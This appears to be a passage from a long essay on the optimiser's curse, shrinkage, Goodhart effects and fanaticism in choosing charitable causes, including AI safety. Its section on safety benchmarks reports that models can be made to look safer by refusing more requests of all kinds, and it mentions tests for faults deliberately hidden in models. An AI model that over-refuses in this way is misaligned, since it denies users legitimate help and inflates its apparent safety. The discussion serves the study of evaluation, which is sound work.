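This adjustment is called shrinkage. It moves an estimate towards the prior average, and it moves noisier estimates further. Suppose t is 2. If one project has an estimate of 3 with an error of 1, its estimate becomes 3 × 4/5 = 2.4. If a second has an estimate of 20 with an error of 10, its estimate becomes 20 × 4/104 = 0.77. The second project looked almost seven times as good as the first, but after shrinkage it looks about a third as good. If s were the same for both, the formula would multiply both estimates by the same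 fraction and leave their order unchanged.

Shrinkage removes the winner's curse completely if the prior and the error model are right. Projects with a shrunken estimate of 2.4 are then worth 2.4 on average, whether or not they ranked first. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), a statistics paper, proves that selecting by estimate does not change the posterior in this case, and concludes that checking the prior is vital.

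Choosing the highest estimate without first shrinking the estimates is dangerous when some are much less accurate than others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five each lose $20, but their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Someone who follows the highest estimate will choose a losing action about 90% of the time, because the highest of the five noisy estimates usually exceeds all five of the more precise ones.

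The problem is worse if nobody knows which estimates are reliable, because the project with the highest estimate may then be the wrong choice as well as a disappointment. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in 2012 that when reliability varies enough, the top performer can be expected to do worse than someone with a less impressive record, because an extreme result is a sign of unreliability. For example, suppose the true values of projects have a standard deviation of 1, half of the estimates have an error of 0.5 and the other half have an error of 3. An estimate of 2 could easily be one of the reliable ones, and the project behind it is worth 0.78 on average. An estimate of 4 is almost certainly unreliable, and the project behind it is worth only 0.43 on average.

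Estimates for bed nets are much more reliable than estimates for AI safety. A donor who ranks both on one list and picks the top entry favours the causes about which the least is known.

### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, applied this reasoning to charity in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He argued against multiplying several rough guesses together and giving to whichever charity has the highest result. He imagined someone who can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but who makes a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. If she took that guess literally, she would let the child drown and give the $1,000 to research.

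Karnofsky compares a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more. The website BeerAdvocate adjusts for small numbers of reviews by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, 3.66. By the same rule, the first restaurant would score (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66)/13 = 3.97 and the second would score 4.70. Karnofsky admits that the site doesn't justify its choice of ten, and that its rankings seem to have changed dramatically when it chose a smaller number.

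He thinks shrinkage also disposes of Pascal's mugging. Suppose the value of a person's actions has a standard deviation of 1, judging by her experience of life, and a stranger claims that paying him is worth X. The claim is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. The formula then gives

X × 1 / (1 + X²),

which is slightly less than 1/X. A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of a billion is worth about a billionth, so the mugger weakens his case by raising his offer, whereas under the leverage penalty he merely gains nothing. Karnofsky contrasts this with a donor who says that she is 99.99% sure the claim is wrong and multiplies it by 0.0001. She feels cautious, but a claim of a billion is still worth 100,000 to her.

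Karnofsky objects to a particular way of calculating expected value, not to maximizing it. He thinks donors can rarely do the correct calculation explicitly either. He prefers charities with strong evidence and conclusions that several unrelated lines of argument support. Independent evidence helps because errors partly cancel. A single estimate of 20 with an error of 10 shrank to 0.77 above. If a hundred independent estimates with the same error averaged 20, their average would have an error of only 1 and would shrink only to 16.

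### Whether shrinkage defeats work on existential risk

A critic replied that Karnofsky's argument refutes the case for work on existential risk only if the prior practically rules out high returns. In Karnofsky's charts, the prior has a standard deviation of 1 and the estimate is 10. On a normal curve, the density at 10 is e^-50 times the density at 0, or about 2 × 10^-22. Someone with that prior is practically certain, before seeing any evidence, that no project is ten standard deviations above average, and the critic denied that anyone knows this.

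The critic illustrated the dispute with a simpler prior. A donor thinks a project has a 50% chance of being worth 1 and one chance in 10,000 of being worth 100, and that otherwise it is worth nothing. The modest outcome contributes 0.5 to the project's expected value and the extreme outcome 0.01. An analyst then reports that the project is worth 100. He is right half the time and otherwise picks one of the three values at random, so he is four times as likely to make this report if it is true as if it is false. The report quadruples the extreme outcome's contribution relative to the modest one's, but the modest outcome still contributes over twelve times as much.

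Karnofsky's conclusion holds in this example, but it depends on the size of the payoff. If the extreme outcome were worth 100,000 and its prior probability were still one in 10,000, it would contribute 20 times as much as the modest outcome before the report and 80 times as much afterwards. Shrinkage keeps extreme outcomes from dominating the donor's estimate only if their prior probability falls faster than their payoff rises.

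The critic also warned against counting the prior twice. An analyst may already have lowered her estimate because it seemed implausibly high. If a donor then shrinks it as though it were unadjusted, he corrects for the same doubt again.

Karnofsky agreed with more of this than his critics expected. He answered that the possibility of a vast gain neither disqualifies a project nor shows that it is a good one. He said he had never thought the adjustment defeated the case for every charity working on existential risk, only for those that give no good reason to expect they will make a difference. Toby Ord, commenting on the original post, accepted shrinkage in general but said that a normal or log-normal prior was wrong for the mugger case. The dispute is therefore about the prior's tail, the part that covers extreme values.

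### The tail of the prior

A quantity has a log-normal distribution if its logarithm follows a bell curve. This distribution suits quantities that vary by multiples, such as a project's value per dollar. Suppose the base-10 logarithm of projects' value has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A typical project is then worth 1, and about one in forty is worth more than 100. Someone estimates that a project is worth 10^10, with an error of three powers of ten either way.

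Shrinkage multiplies the exponent by 1/(1 + 9), which lowers it from 10 to 1. The project's median value is therefore 10. Its mean is higher, because a log-normal distribution has a long upper tail. The posterior variance of the exponent is 9/10, so the mean is

10 × e^((ln 10)² × 0.9/2) ≈ 109.

Before the estimate was made, the same calculation gave a mean of 14, so the claim of ten billion has raised the project's expected value about eightfold.

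Half of the mean of 109 still comes from a 1.4% chance that the project is worth more than about 1,200. If the standard deviation of the prior were two powers of ten instead of one, the mean would be about 1.8 million.

Under a power law, extreme values are much more common. In one version, the chance that a project is worth more than v is 1/v for every v above 1, so one project in a million is worth more than a million. In a steeper version, the chance is 1/v^1.5, so only one project in a billion is worth that much. The table gives a project's expected value after shrinkage under each prior, assuming the estimate has an error of three powers of ten.

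| Raw estimate | Log-normal prior | Power law, 1/v^1.5 | Power law, 1/v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 109 | 8 | 2,500 |
| 10^20 | 1,100 | 1,700 | 10^10 |
| 10^30 | 11,000 | 5 × 10^9 | 4 × 10^19 |

With the log-normal prior, multiplying the estimate by ten billion multiplies the project's expected value by only ten. With a power law, the expected value eventually rises in proportion to the estimate, so the correction becomes a fixed percentage reduction, which a large enough estimate can always outweigh. The 1/v prior is extreme, since the average value of a project under it is infinite before anyone makes an estimate, but the same thing happens with the steeper power law, under which the average is only 3.

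The table assumes the same error in every row. If larger claims also have larger errors, as Karnofsky assumes for the mugger, their adjusted estimates shrink further. But a donor cannot learn which column to use by comparing ordinary charities, because all three priors imply that most projects have modest effects. The priors differ most over projects so unusual that she has never been able to measure one.

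### When the errors have heavy tails

The distribution of the errors also matters. Suppose an estimate is the sum of the true value and an independent error, both normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected true value is then half the estimate. Projects with estimates of 2, 10 and 100 are worth 1, 5 and 50 on average, so choosing a project with a higher estimate always raises the expected value.

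Now suppose that the error follows a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but has much heavier tails. Projects with estimates of 2, 10 and 100 are then worth, on average, about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.02. An estimate of 100 requires either a project far better than a normal distribution would plausibly produce or an enormous error. The error is much more likely, so the estimate gives almost no information about the project.

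Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, who study this problem in AI alignment, proved a general version. If true values have a light tail and independent errors have a heavy one, then as the estimate required for selection gets ever higher, the average true value of the selected projects falls back towards the average for all projects. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang likewise found that the outcome depends on the tail of the error. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which selecting harder on the measure becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

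These results assume that the error is independent of the true value, which is often false. In 2025, Adrien Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped this assumption and found that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when the error and the true value both have light tails. But they also gave an example with heavy-tailed error in which people can over-optimise the measure.

The theorems describe what happens as selection becomes arbitrarily strong, but a donor may compare only a few dozen causes. Many of her estimates also come from multiplying uncertain factors. The errors in those factors multiply as well, and the logarithm of the combined error roughly follows a bell curve. A higher estimate is then still evidence of a better project, but weaker evidence than it appears.

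The heavy-tailed case better describes blunders, such as the factor of ten billion missing from Bostrom's calculation. If one project seems ten billion times better than its rivals, a misplaced factor is more likely than a real advantage of that size, unless someone has checked the calculation and every assumption behind it. Dependence is also common. For example, assuming that trillions of simulated minds will live around every star both raises an estimate and makes it less reliable.

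### Are the top risks overestimated 50,000 times?

A pseudonymous blogger in the effective altruism movement has used a simulation to argue that the curse greatly inflates estimates of existential risk. In the model, a researcher considers 100 possible threats to humanity. Each threat's true probability of causing extinction is at least one in ten million and follows a power law in which threats ten times as dangerous are a tenth as common. Her estimates are typically too high or too low by a factor of 100. She announces the threat with the highest estimate.

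In one run, the top threat seemed to have a 6.64% chance of wiping out humanity, but the true figure was 0.00002%. Over several thousand runs, the median overestimate was a factor of about 60,000. A researcher who considers only ten threats still overestimates the top one by a factor of about 1,000. If her typical error is a factor of 10 instead of 100, the overestimate is roughly 100 times smaller.

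The blogger also gave half of the threats, representing well-understood dangers, an error of one power of ten, and the other half, representing speculative dangers, an error of two. In the median case, the leading speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the leading well-understood one but was actually a quarter as dangerous. Ord's published estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war, so the blogger suggests that someone who finds the AI figure much less certain could reasonably rank nuclear war as the greater danger.

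The simulation shows that ranking wild guesses can produce huge overestimates, but its main result depends on assumptions that nobody can check. The blogger calls the power law "a little dodgy" and chose the minimum so that the top estimates would look like published ones. With that minimum, only one threat in 100,000 has a true probability above 1%. Serious dangers are therefore almost ruled out before the researcher estimates anything, and an apparent danger of 5% is bound to come out as an error. The blogger based the size of the errors, two powers of ten, on disagreements among forecasters. This could understate the forecasters' errors if they share mistakes, and overstate the errors of the best informed.

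Many people have also examined the arguments about AI, whereas each name on the list of 100 was rated only once. If a second group estimated the risk from scratch, the selection effect wouldn't apply, because nobody would have used that estimate to choose AI. The blogger answers that the groups who rank AI highest have influenced each other for twenty years, and that people who find the danger small tend to leave the field. Every later estimate would then repeat the original error because it relied on the same assumptions. This is a good reason to seek estimates from people outside the field, but it doesn't show that the error is a factor of 50,000 or that it exists at all.

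Even after a correction that large, the strength of the argument from large numbers depends on how many future lives are at stake. Dividing Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety, 10^-14 per dollar, by 50,000 leaves 2 × 10^-19. If 10^17 future lives are at stake, AI safety still saves a life for about $50. But if the risk of extinction stays at one in six every century, with a population of ten billion, the correction raises the cost of saving a life from about $1,700 to more than $80 million. The curse can also inflate estimates of the number of lives at stake, because a donor who compares several scenarios for the future and acts on the one with the highest stakes tends to select an overestimate.

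### Where the prior comes from

Every correction above needs a prior, and Ben-Haim asks where anyone would get one. An insurance company can use thousands of past claims, but a funder of AI safety has no such record and may not know which projects count as similar. Karnofsky raised the same difficulty in 2011. A deworming charity might be grouped with other deworming charities, with health charities or with altruistic spending of every kind, and nobody had the averages for any of these groups.

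*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains that shrinkage guarantees unbiased results only if the analyst's prior matches the real distribution of values. People who are unsure tend to choose a prior that is too wide, so they shrink their estimates too little and part of the curse remains. Smith and Winkler suggest a hierarchical prior, which estimates the spread of true values from the options themselves. This works well for a hundred health programmes with measured results, but less well when all the estimates are guesses, because the guesses may vary widely even if the projects' true values do not.

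A former GiveWell analyst, who worked for over two years on its main cost-effectiveness models, concluded that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic and called them wrong-way reductions. Meaningness' *Wrong-way reductions* defines the term as replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder, or even impossible, to solve. To correct her estimate of one project, a donor has to estimate how the values of all possible projects are distributed and how large her own errors tend to be, which may be no easier than judging the project itself. The analyst recommended using several different models and being more suspicious of conclusions that rest on made-up probabilities.

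Choosing the project that looks good under the largest number of models does not escape the optimizer's curse, because some projects will do well on that count by luck and the donor will again select for error. A donor who refuses to write down a prior also still relies on one. When GiveWell divided its estimate for deworming by about eight because so much depended on a single trial, it used a judgement about how often such results hold up. Stating the prior at least lets other people see that judgement and test how much the answer changes without it.

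Arbital's objection is that choosing the option with the highest value also tends to pick out mistakes in the prior. Suppose a donor's prior is reasonable for almost every kind of project but gives one strange possibility a probability of 10^-15 when 10^-40 would be right. The mistake doesn't matter if she compares only a few health charities. But if she searches every project she can think of for the highest shrunken value, and the strange possibility involves 10^52 lives, she will pick it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined "Goodhart's curse", was concerned with powerful AI systems that search far more options than any person could, but a movement that spends decades looking for the most important cause also searches widely.

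Better evidence makes the choice of prior less important. When the estimate had an error of three powers of ten, doubling the standard deviation of the log-normal prior raised the project's expected value from 109 to 1.8 million, a factor of about 17,000. With an error of only half a power of ten, the same doubling would change the expected value by a factor of 28. Averaging 36 of the rougher estimates would reduce the error to half a power of ten if their errors were independent. The errors in published estimates for work on existential risk are not independent, since several of these estimates reuse Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 1%.

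## When a priority score becomes a target

Random error is enough to produce the optimiser's curse. A score for ranking causes can also fail because someone applies it to cases unlike those it was designed for, because a project raises its score without doing any good, or because people seeking funding learn how to raise their scores.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, created a framework for comparing problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives a quantitative version for people choosing careers, and calls the first two factors scale and solvability. Each factor is a ratio:

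- Scale = good done / share of the problem solved
- Solvability = share of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra dollar

When we multiply the three factors, the share of the problem solved and the percentage increase in spending cancel, which leaves the good done per extra dollar. Suppose that eliminating a disease would give people 10^9 more years of healthy life, that the world spends $100 million a year fighting it, and that doubling this spending would solve 10% of the problem. One more dollar raises spending by one part in 10^8, so it buys about 10^9 × 0.1 × 10^-8 = 1 healthy year.

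The forum post *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains that 80,000 Hours used to score solvability qualitatively, then redefined it as the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that the framework gives too much weight to how few resources a problem receives.

Because the ratios vary so much, 80,000 Hours converts them into logarithmic scores, in which two more points mean a ratio ten times as large. Users can then add the scores instead of multiplying the ratios. Scale runs from 0 to 16, neglectedness from 0 to 12, and solvability from 0 (doubling the effort solves 0.01% of the problem) to 8 (doubling the effort solves all of it).

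Imagine an AI problem that only one person works on, and whose solution would cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. It gets 16 for scale and 12 for neglectedness. Even if it gets 0 for solvability, a second worker would double the effort and lower the risk by

0.1 × 0.0001 = 10^-5.

Even a solvability score of zero implies that one person can reduce the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. The 80,000 Hours conversion table gives the same figure for a total of 28 points, though the organisation advises against relying on such figures.

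### How scale overwhelms solvability

Suppose a funder enters the number of future lives directly. If 10^16 lives of a hundred years each are at stake and AI poses a 1% risk to them, solving the problem would be worth 10^16 years of life. The table compares this with the disease above, assuming equal spending on both.

| | Disease | AI, lowest solvability score | AI, much less solvable |
|---|---|---|---|
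| Years of life if solved | 10^9 | 10^16 | 10^16 |
| Share solved by doubling the effort | 10% | 0.01% | one billionth |
| Years gained by doubling the effort | 10^8 | 10^12 | 10^7 |

AI's advantage in scale is worth 14 points, but solvability scores span only 8. AI therefore ranks ahead by a factor of 10,000 even with the lowest solvability score. If doubling the effort would solve only a billionth of the problem, the disease should rank ahead by a factor of ten, but the scoring table has no row for a fraction that small.

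80,000 Hours keeps its scale scores below this level. Its table treats a 1% cut in the risk of extinction as equivalent to saving a billion years of healthy life annually. If 10^16 lives are at stake, a health programme of that size would have to run for ten million years to do as much good. The lower scores come from a judgement about how to trade one kind of benefit against another, which 80,000 Hours calls extremely uncertain and does not fully explain. It also tells users to score a problem by whichever kind of benefit is largest, which favours the benefit they have overestimated most.

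The resulting gaps are still very large. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, the 2016 scores rated AI risk over a thousand times as promising as health in the developing world. 80,000 Hours says its scores suggest differences of up to 10,000 times, but it does not believe the differences are that large. A very high score may be a mistake, and work on a less pressing problem may prove useful in unexpected ways.

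### Rules of thumb outside their range

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which selecting on a proxy can break its link with the goal. The regressional kind is the optimiser's curse. An extremal Goodhart effect occurs when selection leads to cases so unusual that the old relationship no longer holds. For example, an instrument may measure ordinary winds well but read too low in a hurricane.

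Discounts for uncertainty can fail in the same way. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky imagines a donor who compares rotavirus vaccines with research that might help humanity settle space. She halves her estimate for the vaccines twice. She cuts her estimate for space research by 95%, then by 75%, 80% and another 95%, which leaves 1/8,000 of it. She has discounted space research 2,000 times as heavily as vaccines, which would be enough to settle most comparisons between health charities. But if her original estimate for space research was 10^16 lives, her discounted estimate is still more than 10^12 lives.

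People learn how large such discounts should be from projects whose results someone eventually measures. They cannot learn from those projects whether an estimate about the next billion years is too high by a factor of ten or ten billion. This is an argument about how the method could fail. Karnofsky's donor is fictional, and no one has checked such discounts against outcomes in the far future.

The neglectedness ratio may have a similar weakness. Like Greaves and MacAskill, 80,000 Hours expects early money to do the most good. This assumes funders can tell which opportunities are best. In a field with no proven methods, the first $10 million might achieve very little until a later discovery makes it clear what to work on.

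### Raising the indicator without lowering the risk

A causal Goodhart effect occurs when someone acts on a proxy in a way that breaks its connection with the goal. For example, a teacher can raise grades by altering them, without improving what students learn. Similarly, a publicity campaign could persuade researchers to give lower estimates of extinction risk in surveys without making AI systems any less dangerous. The survey example is hypothetical, but there is evidence of a related problem with safety benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare how safely models behave.

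In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. They combined the results of 12 ability tests into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models, then compared the models' ranking by that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical. The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. For all the safety scores below, higher means safer.

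| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups equally | 33% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to defeat its safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
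| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. A developer can raise the score on one of these by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety. The improvement may be real, since a more capable model may well repeat fewer myths, but a funder should not credit safety research with an improvement that would have happened anyway. The same increase in capability also tends to give the model more information that could help someone build a weapon.

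In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same aspect of safety often ranked the models differently. Benchmarks' use of another AI model to grade answers predicted their agreement better than a shared subject did. A word like "bias" can cover several unrelated faults, so the disagreement doesn't prove that the benchmarks are bad.

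One of the clearest problems was with BBQ, a test of social bias whose accuracy score correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Many of its questions ask about something the accompanying description leaves open, so a wrong answer can come from either prejudice or poor reasoning. Companies often report this score as their only measure of bias when they release a new model. Desai and colleagues also found that models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones. A developer can therefore raise a model's score for refusing harmful requests by making it refuse more requests of all kinds.

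Tests of AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks in several steps, have similar faults. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides which were unsafe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that a program which always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 out of 1 on the benchmark's main measure. Five of the 21 models they tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a model that tries and fails can look as safe as one that refuses.

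Wang and colleagues also give a reason for caution about findings like these. With seven models, they found a strong trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 there was almost no correlation (+0.02). All the models dated from 2024 and 2025, and they ran each model on each test only once.

Even a good benchmark may reveal little about catastrophe. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 81% test only for dangers that the designers had specified in advance, and that only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish between more and less serious harm. A model's failure rate also differs from the amount of harm it causes, because users make some kinds of request far more often than others. One model refused 98% of requests about self-harm and 85% of requests for sexual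 content. After weighting by how common the requests are, the second kind of failure is about 800 times as frequent. (The paper's table puts the frequency for sexual content at 1.2 × 10^-3, but its formula gives about 9 × 10^-3.)

These studies document weaknesses in the benchmarks. None of them followed a funder or developer over time to see whether pursuing a benchmark left the risk of catastrophe unchanged, so the claim that it does is an inference.

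### When applicants know the formula

An adversarial Goodhart effect occurs when other people with their own goals respond to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the story, which may be a legend, of British officials in India who offered a reward for dead cobras. People responded by breeding cobras and killing them.

A funder who multiplies the number of lives at stake by the risk difference gives applicants a similar incentive. Applicants can't claim to lower a risk by more than 100%, but they can claim any number of future lives. Suppose two teams propose identical research, and one counts 10^17 people on Earth while the other counts 10^52 simulated minds. The second team's score is 10^35 times as high. Like Pascal's mugger, the team has raised a number that nobody can check. It need not be lying, since this ranking also favours applicants who sincerely believe in the largest futures.

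Applicants can also define the problem in a way that raises their score. 80,000 Hours warns that people can make a problem look more pressing by describing it narrowly, and that scale and neglectedness must refer to the same problem. If an applicant rates scale for "AI catastrophe", which the world spends perhaps $1 billion addressing, but neglectedness for one technique that receives $1 million, the score rises by six points, making the project look a thousand times better than it should.

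There is little direct evidence that applicants for AI safety grants inflate the stakes. Ren and colleagues list wanting to appeal to grant-makers as one cause of "safetywashing", but they did not study any applications. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of AI testing, cites a review under the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that found misaligned incentives and a risk of gaming in AI benchmarks. That finding supports the general concern but does not show how often applicants inflate the stakes.

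### Why these failures are hard to notice

IBM once paid programmers for each line of code, according to Arbital. A manager could discover the problem with that measure by checking whether longer programs worked any better. Health charities can also check a proxy against the goal, for example by seeing whether fewer children fall ill when a vaccine programme reports more injections.

Work on existential risk has no such check, since humanity would probably survive for decades even if the research were useless. The funder sees papers, benchmark scores and new organisations, and may treat these as evidence of success. If she uses them to choose the next grants, she repeats the original mistake with more confidence.

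### Limiting the weight of one argument

In a 2014 essay, Karnofsky describes "sequence thinking" as combining one's best guesses in a single model and accepting the result. For making decisions, he prefers "cluster thinking", which means considering a choice from several perspectives, such as a cost-effectiveness estimate, expert opinion and the record of similar projects. Each perspective is weighted according to how likely its conclusion is to survive further study. An uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty gets no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is 10 times as promising.

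This protects her against a single bad input. Karnofsky cites Robin Hanson's case for paying to have one's body frozen in the hope of later revival, which depends on ten claims that Hanson considers each 50% to 80% likely. If each has a 65% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 1.3%. If the correct probability for one of them is instead 10^-5, the chance falls to about one in five million.

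But cluster thinking can also lead people to ignore a large, real difference. GiveWell acknowledges that a cluster thinker may give "Charity A seems like the better organization" the same weight as a claim that Charity B's goal is 200 billion times as important. Cluster thinkers' mistakes are also harder for other people to find than sequence thinkers' mistakes. Karnofsky adds that people who rely on cluster thinking often have reasonable beliefs about subjects they barely know, but improve less with study than sequence thinkers do.

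### Splitting the money

A funder can also divide its money between several worldviews, sets of debatable beliefs that each favour a different kind of giving. One might favour proven health programmes, another farm animals and another the prevention of global catastrophes. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky defends this policy partly on grounds of expected value. He estimates that in some causes, spending ten times as much would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and returns fall this sharply in each once it has received a tenth of the budget. Suppose also that a tenth of the budget produces 5 units of good under the best worldview and 1 unit under each of the other nine. Dividing the money equally then produces 5 + 9 = 14 units, while giving it all to the best produces 2 × 5 = 10.

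This works only if the worldviews are fairly close in value. If the best one is worth v, splitting the money produces v + 9 and concentrating it produces 2v, so concentrating it is better once v is above nine. The argument from large numbers implies a gap of thousands or millions. Karnofsky accepts that a gap of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. He thinks the plausible worldviews are roughly similar in expected value, but he bases this on something like cluster thinking, so someone who rejects cluster thinking has little reason to accept this defence of splitting the money.

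He also offers a defence that doesn't require comparing the worldviews. If people with different values had to agree on a policy before knowing who would be rich, they might agree that whoever ended up with most of the money should support everyone's main causes. Under his assumption about returns, the rich person's own cause would do half as much good as it could have, while the others would gain a great deal. Working in several areas also leaves a funder with experienced staff if its views change.

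The drawback is that some of the money goes to causes the funder thinks are worse. The funder also has to decide what counts as a separate worldview. If concern about AI and concern about pandemics count as two, work on existential risk gets two shares instead of one.

### Goals that someone can check

Funders can get more feedback by paying for results that would show up within a few years. For example, an AI safety grant might aim for a test that detects faults researchers have deliberately hidden in a model, with an independent team choosing the faults. If the test misses them, the funder learns this long before any catastrophe.

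Better measures make such goals harder to meet by accident. Ren and colleagues compared two ways of measuring whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, so it mostly showed which model knew more, while the other had a correlation of 20.1%. They recommend that designers of new safety benchmarks always report how closely the benchmark correlates with capability. If R-Judge scores were the average of a model's accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe ones, the program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.5, no better than guessing.

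However, an intermediate goal is still a proxy, and developers may learn to detect planted faults without learning to detect natural ones. The policy also favours work that produces measurable results quickly, although a theoretical project might matter more and produce none for ten years.

### The case for a better model

A defender of explicit scores can reply that each of these failures shows how to improve the model. If the solvability scale stops at 0.01%, its designers can add lower rows. If applicants inflate the stakes, the funder can set one figure for all of them. If a benchmark tracks capability, researchers can adjust for it. People can make these corrections because the assumptions are written down, which is also why GiveWell considers sequence thinking better for discussion and for reaching a deep understanding of a subject.

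Informal judgement also uses proxies that applicants can cultivate. A cluster thinker may rely on an organisation's reputation, the opinions of people she regards as experts, or how normal a proposal sounds. Karnofsky thinks that stranger conclusions should need stronger support. That rule helps prevent bizarre mistakes, but it also counts against causes that most people have never considered, which are the ones the neglectedness ratio is meant to find.

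Arbital's warning about flawed priors also applies to these repairs, because a wide search for the highest score will tend to find whatever errors the repairs leave behind. Its entry suggests limiting the damage in AI systems through "mild optimization", which stops short of pursuing the highest possible score, and by staying close to options people have already checked. A funder could do something similar by using scores to reject weak projects, then choosing among the rest on other grounds. 80,000 Hours already treats a difference of up to three points, or a factor of about 30, as a close call. A funder who extends that caution to much larger gaps will make fewer large mistakes, but may pass over a project that really is a thousand times better.

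## Fanaticism and the arguments for and against it

A funder who knew exactly how likely a grant was to succeed and how many lives depended on it could still doubt that a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of success should ever outweigh a good she could do for certain. Philosophers disagree about this. Several of the main arguments on both sides do not assume that expected value is the right guide, so accepting or rejecting that rule does not settle the question.

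### The definition

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) compares a safe option, which produces some value v for certain, with a risky option, which produces a larger value V with probability ε and nothing otherwise. Fanaticism is the thesis that for every finite v, however large, and every ε above zero, however small, some finite V is large enough to make the risky option better.

Anyone who maximizes expected value and thinks that value has no upper limit has to accept this. The safe option has an expected value of v and the risky option has an expected value of ε × V, so the risky option is better whenever

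V > v / ε.

The argument for fanaticism depends on the assumption that value has no upper limit. If no outcome could be worth more than some maximum M, no prize with a probability below v/M could have a higher expected value than a guaranteed outcome worth v. On a total view, value has no maximum because each extra happy life adds as much value as the last.

A fanatic who maximizes expected value will still reject a long shot if its benefit is too small for its probability. She only has to agree that some larger benefit, at the same probability, would change her mind. Someone who rejects fanaticism can still act on a one-in-100-million chance of preventing extinction, if she ignores only probabilities smaller than that.

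The thesis also has a negative form, according to which any certain harm is better than a tiny risk of something sufficiently worse. Tarsney expects many people to find this less counterintuitive than the positive form, but the formal arguments apply equally to both.

### Bed nets or positronium

In Wilkinson's main example, Dyson's Wager (named after the physicist Freeman Dyson), someone has $2,000 to give away. A bed-net charity would certainly prevent one death with it. Another charity studies how to compute with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, positronium computers might run blissful minds forever. There is a tiny chance that the research would fail without this donation but succeed with it, creating infinitely many such lives.

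If the chance of success is one in 10^100, someone who funds the research will almost certainly have let a person die for nothing, and Wilkinson admits that his own intuition is against funding it. Infinitely many lives make the example more striking, but a finite number would also work. At those odds, expected value favours the research if it could create more than 10^100 lives. If some finite number of lives is enough to make the research better, infinitely many must be enough too.

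Wilkinson gives the intuition little weight because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a false-positive rate of one in 100 as when the rate was one in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These experiments show that people wrongly treat 1% as zero, but not that it is wrong to treat 10^-100 as zero.

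Another way to explain the intuition away is to say that people cannot imagine how good a vast prize would be. An example from Tarsney makes this explanation harder to defend. We can either guarantee hundreds of millions of years of justice and happiness for everyone on Earth, or take a gamble that has one chance in 10^100 of producing an even better future and otherwise ends all life immediately. The sure option is also too large to imagine, yet most people still refuse the gamble.

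The philosopher Bradley Monton objects to fanaticism on different grounds. He argues that maximizing expected value works well over a long series of bets, but each of us lives only once, and too briefly for such bets to average out. Wilkinson replies that this matters less in ethics, because how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and even fanatical choices will turn out well overall if people repeat them often enough. But if each bet had a one in 10^100 chance of winning, and ten billion people each made one independent bet every second for a billion years, the chance of even one win would be about 3 in 10^74. Wilkinson thinks the universe plausibly contains infinitely many people making decisions, which would be enough, but his reply then depends on people far beyond our reach.

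### A chain of small trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a woman on her deathbed. God gives her a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he then offers 100 years with probability 0.999². Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

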